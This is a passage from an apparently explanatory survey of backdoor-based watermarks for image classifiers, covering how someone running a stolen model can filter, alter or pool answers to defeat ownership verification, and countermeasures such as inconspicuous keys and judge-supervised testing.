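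This is the best result so far against the two attacks in sequence. But WRK targets the boundary between an ordinary image and its stamped version, and a class-feature watermark has no such pairs. An attack designed for the new scheme would be a harder test. The owner also has to measure the false positive rate, because the images share one label.

Zhu and colleagues object to wrong labels in general. They argue that watermarks that use them survive removal mainly by distorting the model's decision boundaries around the key images, which makes the model easier to fool with adversarial examples. They report a similar weakness even in models that have memorised random labels. One of their attacks looks for a pattern that seems to explain the wrong labels and adds it to new images. This attack requires the correct label of each key image, so it doesn't apply directly to abstract pictures, which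 have none.

Their alternative uses an image generator to create unusual, difficult examples of the normal classes, and trains the model to label them correctly. They also train the model to be a "friendly teacher", so that a copy can more easily learn the same behaviour from its outputs. Using correct labels avoids planting errors in the model, but brings back the risk of false positives known from frontier stitching.

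## Refusing or altering the verification queries

A thief doesn't have to remove the watermark if they can stop the owner from reading it. Whoever runs the service receives every query before the model does, and can refuse the query, alter its image or replace the model's answer. The owner then can't see the key labels, even though the stolen weights may still encode all of them.

Abstract pictures with random labels make good keys for a vehicle classifier because they look unlike anything else it has to classify. The network memorises them easily, and they hardly affect how it recognises trucks. But customers rarely send such pictures, so the thief can look out for them.

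### Detecting unusual queries

Hitaj and Mancini (2018), in *Have You Stolen My Model?*, built a detector largely out of the stolen model. They removed the output layer, ran photographs and abstract images through the remaining layers, and trained a small network to distinguish the two kinds by their activations. This took less than two minutes on an ordinary laptop. The detectors were 93% to 96% accurate when tested with five well-known ImageNet networks as the stolen model.

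When the detector flags a query, the service returns a random class. Refusing to answer would be simpler, but would help the owner. Suppose a ten-class service refuses 93 of 100 key images and returns the key label for the other seven. An unrelated model would have a one in ten million chance of matching all seven, and the owner can fairly exclude the refusals if they chose this rule beforehand. If the service instead gives random answers to the 93, about nine of them will match the key labels by chance. Together with the seven real matches, that makes about 16, which is below the 21 the owner needs.

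Random answers are less useful to a thief whose model has 1,000 classes. They almost never match the key labels by chance, so the owner needs only three matches. If the detector misses keys as often as its overall accuracy suggests, four to seven out of 100 go undetected. For an ImageNet model, that would usually be enough to show copying, although Hitaj and Mancini assume that such a small share would not raise an alarm.

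They also assume, without measuring service quality, that ordinary users get good service because the stolen model is good. If the detector's errors fall equally on both kinds of image, 4% to 7% of customers' photographs get a random class. A service that was right 75% of the time would then lose three to five percentage points of accuracy.

*Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting* (Namba and Sakuma, 2019) describes a gentler way to treat suspicious queries. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs reproduces them well but tends to lose stamps and noise. The thief flags a query if the reconstruction differs too much from the original, or if the stolen model's answers to the two differ too much. The model then classifies the reconstruction instead of the original. The table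 shows how often this method detected different kinds of key, and the match rates when the model was given only reconstructions.

| Key images | Detected, CIFAR-10 | Detected, CIFAR-100 | Match rate, CIFAR-10 | Match rate, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with random labels (DeepSigns) | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| Stamped photographs | 98–100% | 91–100% | 2–39% | 1–35% |
| Noisy photographs | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
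| Handwritten digits with one shared label | 27% | 4% | 100% | 68% |
| Adversarial examples with correct labels | 100% | 47% | 73% | 56% |

The DeepSigns key set had 30 images, so 23% is seven matches. With ten classes, the owner would need ten matches to keep the probability of a false positive below 0.001. The attack mostly failed on the handwritten digits, probably because an autoencoder can easily reproduce such simple shapes. Namba and Sakuma did not test abstract pictures.

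Each of the two alarms is set to go off for 5% of ordinary images, so the thief alters between 5% and 10% of customers' queries. The model still classifies many of the reconstructed images correctly. For the DeepSigns models, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.3% to 63.3% on CIFAR-100. The thief needed 5,000 ordinary images for the autoencoder and the alarms.

### Altering every query

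A thief who can't recognise the keys can alter every image instead. Lukas and colleagues tested several ways of doing this. On CIFAR-10, smoothing, which blurs the image, and reconstruction with an autoencoder both worked against the random labels of Adi and colleagues and against noisy photographs, and neither lowered the model's accuracy by more than five points. Neither worked on ImageNet. One reason may be that the decision threshold was much lower there. With random labels, the owner needed one match out of 100 on ImageNet and 16 on CIFAR-10. With noisy photographs, the owner needed up to three on ImageNet and up to 49 on CIFAR-10. A Gaussian blur left both watermarks detectable on CIFAR-10, so the smoothing that worked presumably used a mean or median filter.

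Altering every image substantially reduces the model's accuracy when the key depends on features that the model also needs. *Robust and Imperceptible Black-box DNN Watermarking Based on Fourier Perturbation Analysis* (Liu, Wu and Zhang, 2022) hid a faint pattern in the broader variations of light and colour, which image compression tends to preserve. On one CIFAR-10 network, compressing all images to JPEG quality 60 lowered the match rate from 97% to 35%, but accuracy also fell from 91.3% to 83.8%. At quality 40, the match rate was 3% and the accuracy 75.6%.

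However, their keys are a poor choice for other reasons. They all share one label, an extra class that exists only for the watermark. A thief with the weights can see that a ten-class model has eleven outputs and ignore the last one.

In 2026, Poursiami and colleagues tested a cruder disturbance by running watermarked AdaptHD classifiers on a reprogrammable chip and lowering its voltage or raising its clock speed until it made errors. The owner could still verify the watermark when these errors lowered accuracy by up to 22 points. Worse errors defeated the test but also ruined the classifier or stopped it from answering in time, so a thief gains little from disturbing all answers equally. They did not test a filter that picks out the keys, which were geometric patterns or random numbers and probably easy to spot.

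### Pooling the answers of several models

Hitaj and Mancini's other attack needs no detector. The thief steals several models for the same task, each with a different owner's watermark, and answers each query with the class that gets the most votes. If no class wins, the thief returns one model's answer at random. Nearly all the models give the same class for an ordinary image, such as a photograph of a truck, but only one owner's model has learned the key label for that owner's abstract picture, so the others can outvote it.

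Researchers trained seven networks to recognise handwritten digits, and also trained each one to give randomly chosen labels to ten abstract images. Every network gave the assigned labels to all its own key images and was more than 99% accurate. When all seven networks voted, an owner recovered 25.5% of the key labels on average, compared with 34% when three voted.

A simple calculation gives a similar result for three models. If the other two models answer independently and at random, at least one of them returns the key label 19% of the time. All three disagree 72% of the time, and the service then picks the key label in a third of those cases, so it returns the key label 43% of the time overall. The measured rate may be lower because the other models sometimes agree on an odd image, although with ten keys per model the difference could also be chance.

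Whether the thief escapes, as Hitaj and Mancini conclude, depends on how many keys the owner has. Two or three matches out of ten do not prove copying. With 100 keys, the same rate gives about 25 matches, which an unrelated ten-class model would reach about once in 77,000 tests. With 50 keys, the owner would need 14 matches but would get 12 or 13 on average. An owner who used MPAI's threshold of 40% would miss the copy in all three cases.

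Hitaj and Mancini put the recoverable share at about 15% for seven ImageNet models. With 1,000 classes, two matches out of ten would be strong evidence, so pooling hardly protects the thief. Pooling also multiplies the computation needed for each answer and gives several owners a reason to sue. Accuracy is less of a problem, since groups of good models often do better than single ones, but they did not measure accuracy here.

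### The capsulation attack

Li, Wang and Zhu argue in *Measure and Countermeasure of the Capsulation Attack Against Backdoor-Based Deep Neural Network* that hiding what the keys look like from a thief conflicts with public proof of ownership. A third party has to check that the keys come from the agreed procedure, so the procedure has to be public. A thief can then use it to make any number of sample keys, even without the owner's secret.

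In the capsulation attack, the thief trains a classifier to separate these samples from customers' ordinary queries. The classifier is then wrapped around the stolen model, where it lets ordinary queries through and changes the label returned for suspected keys.

Li and colleagues measure how well a scheme resists this with the capsulation attack score:

$$\text{CAS} = 2\left(1-\max_f \text{AUC}(f)\right).$$

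AUC(*f*) is the probability that filter *f* rates a randomly chosen key as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary query. A filter that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, which gives a score of 1. A perfect filter gives a score of 0, and one with an AUC of 0.93 gives 0.14.

Nobody can try every possible filter, so a measured score is only an upper bound on a scheme's security. Li and colleagues tried four simple types of classifier on keys made with noise, extreme pixel values, stamps and faint hidden patterns. More complex classifiers and more samples lowered the scores, so a good score against a weak filter is little evidence that a scheme would withstand a determined thief.

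### Key images that look ordinary

The obvious countermeasure is to make the keys resemble the images that customers send. In *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2019) trained two networks against each other, one to hide a logo in a photograph and the other to tell the result from the original. The researchers acknowledge that a smaller change is harder for the thief to detect but also harder for the marked model to learn. They also rely on the thief not having the network that hides the logo.

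Namba and Sakuma used unaltered training images with wrong labels as keys, so no filter can find anything unusual in the images. But their early tests showed that pruning or further training quickly removed these keys, so they added exponential weighting. Lee and colleagues later found that the combination still did badly against fine-tuning.

Using ordinary images as keys also helps a thief who combines the answers of several models. The other models' predictions vary widely on an abstract picture, but on a photograph of a frog with the key label "truck", nearly all of them predict "frog" and outvote the marked copy almost every time. Even with just one mediocre classifier that lacks the watermark, the thief could notice when the marked copy gives a confident answer that makes no sense.

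Li, Wang and Zhu also use training images, but compute each label by hashing the image together with a secret. Their keys passed the filters, and the model's accuracy was about the same as with other keys. On CIFAR-10, it was 92.49% with 100 of these keys and 92.40% with 100 noise images. They did not test whether the keys survive fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues' scheme is also open to false claims. With ten classes, the hash gives about one image in ten its correct label. A dishonest claimant could try about 1,000 images, keep 100 that are correctly labelled, and register them as a key set that every accurate model will match. The security proof doesn't cover this because it assumes each key is drawn at random, although the claimant chooses the images. To prevent it, the judge would have to reject correct labels, as Adi and colleagues' Verify does, but Li and colleagues don't list this check.

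GradSigns uses no wrong labels, so neither a filter nor a vote finds a suspicious answer. Aramoon and colleagues argue that a thief who can't recognise the owner's queries would have to corrupt paying customers' answers too. When the service rounded its probabilities to one decimal place, Aramoon and colleagues could still read the watermark by making larger changes to the images. But the method takes thousands of queries, which a service could notice.

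*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a scheme much like Zhao and colleagues' tagged prompts, with a digital signature accompanying each key image. The paper proves that people who can only query the model can't detect the watermark. But as with the tagged prompts, a thief who has copied the model can leave out the part that checks the signatures.

### Sending fewer queries or spreading them out

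A test with few queries attracts less attention, and four queries can be enough if the copy is intact. An unmarked ten-class model has a one in 10,000 chance of matching all four random labels. But a short test can tolerate few mismatches, so it is less reliable if the copy has been damaged. Namba and Sakuma's watermark was almost always recognisable with ten queries. With five, the chance that a marked model outscored an unmarked one fell to about 85% in the worst case, after pruning.

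Sending fewer queries doesn't help against a filter that judges each image separately. If the filter catches 93% of keys, it will catch all four keys in a four-query test about three quarters of the time. Against this filter, the owner of a ten-class model would need roughly 500 keys for a 90% chance of proving the copy at the 0.001 level, and planting that many exceptions may harm the model's accuracy.

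The owner can also spread the queries over weeks and several accounts and mix them with ordinary photographs. This avoids a burst of strange images from one customer, but each key image still looks strange on its own. In ChainMarks, a thief could link keys from different accounts, because hashing one key image produces the next.

Spreading out the test may also tempt the owner to check the count after every answer and stop as soon as it looks convincing. This makes the real false positive rate higher than the calculated one, because each check is another opportunity for a model to pass by chance. The owner should fix the keys, their number and the threshold before the first query. The thief may also replace the model halfway through the test, so that the count mixes the answers of two models.

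### Testing under a judge's supervision

All these tests assume that the suspect's answers come from the suspect's model. *Cert-LAS* (2026), a paper on watermarking image generators, criticises earlier schemes for the same assumption, because a thief can first look for the watermark and then alter the answers that would reveal it.

A judge can sometimes expose a filter by sending the same abstract picture several times, because an ordinary classifier normally repeats its answer and a filter that answers at random does not. The thief can avoid detection this way by computing the false answer from the image, as DAWN does. A filter also doesn't prove theft, because an honest company may want to screen out images that its model wasn't built for.

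It is more effective for the judge to obtain the model from the suspect by court order and query it without the surrounding software. If the service pools several models, the judge can test each one separately. The keys no longer need to be inconspicuous, so the owner can use abstract pictures with random labels, which keep the false positive rate easy to calculate. However, the owner must persuade the judge to order the test without a convincing black-box result, and an innocent competitor may have to disclose a valuable model.

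The judge must also check that the suspect hands over the model that runs the public service. One way is to send the same ordinary photographs to the model and to the service, and compare their mistakes as well as their correct answers. A thief could try to pass this check with a clean substitute trained on the stolen model's answers. But if the substitute were good enough to pass, the thief could run the service with it and would not need a filter.
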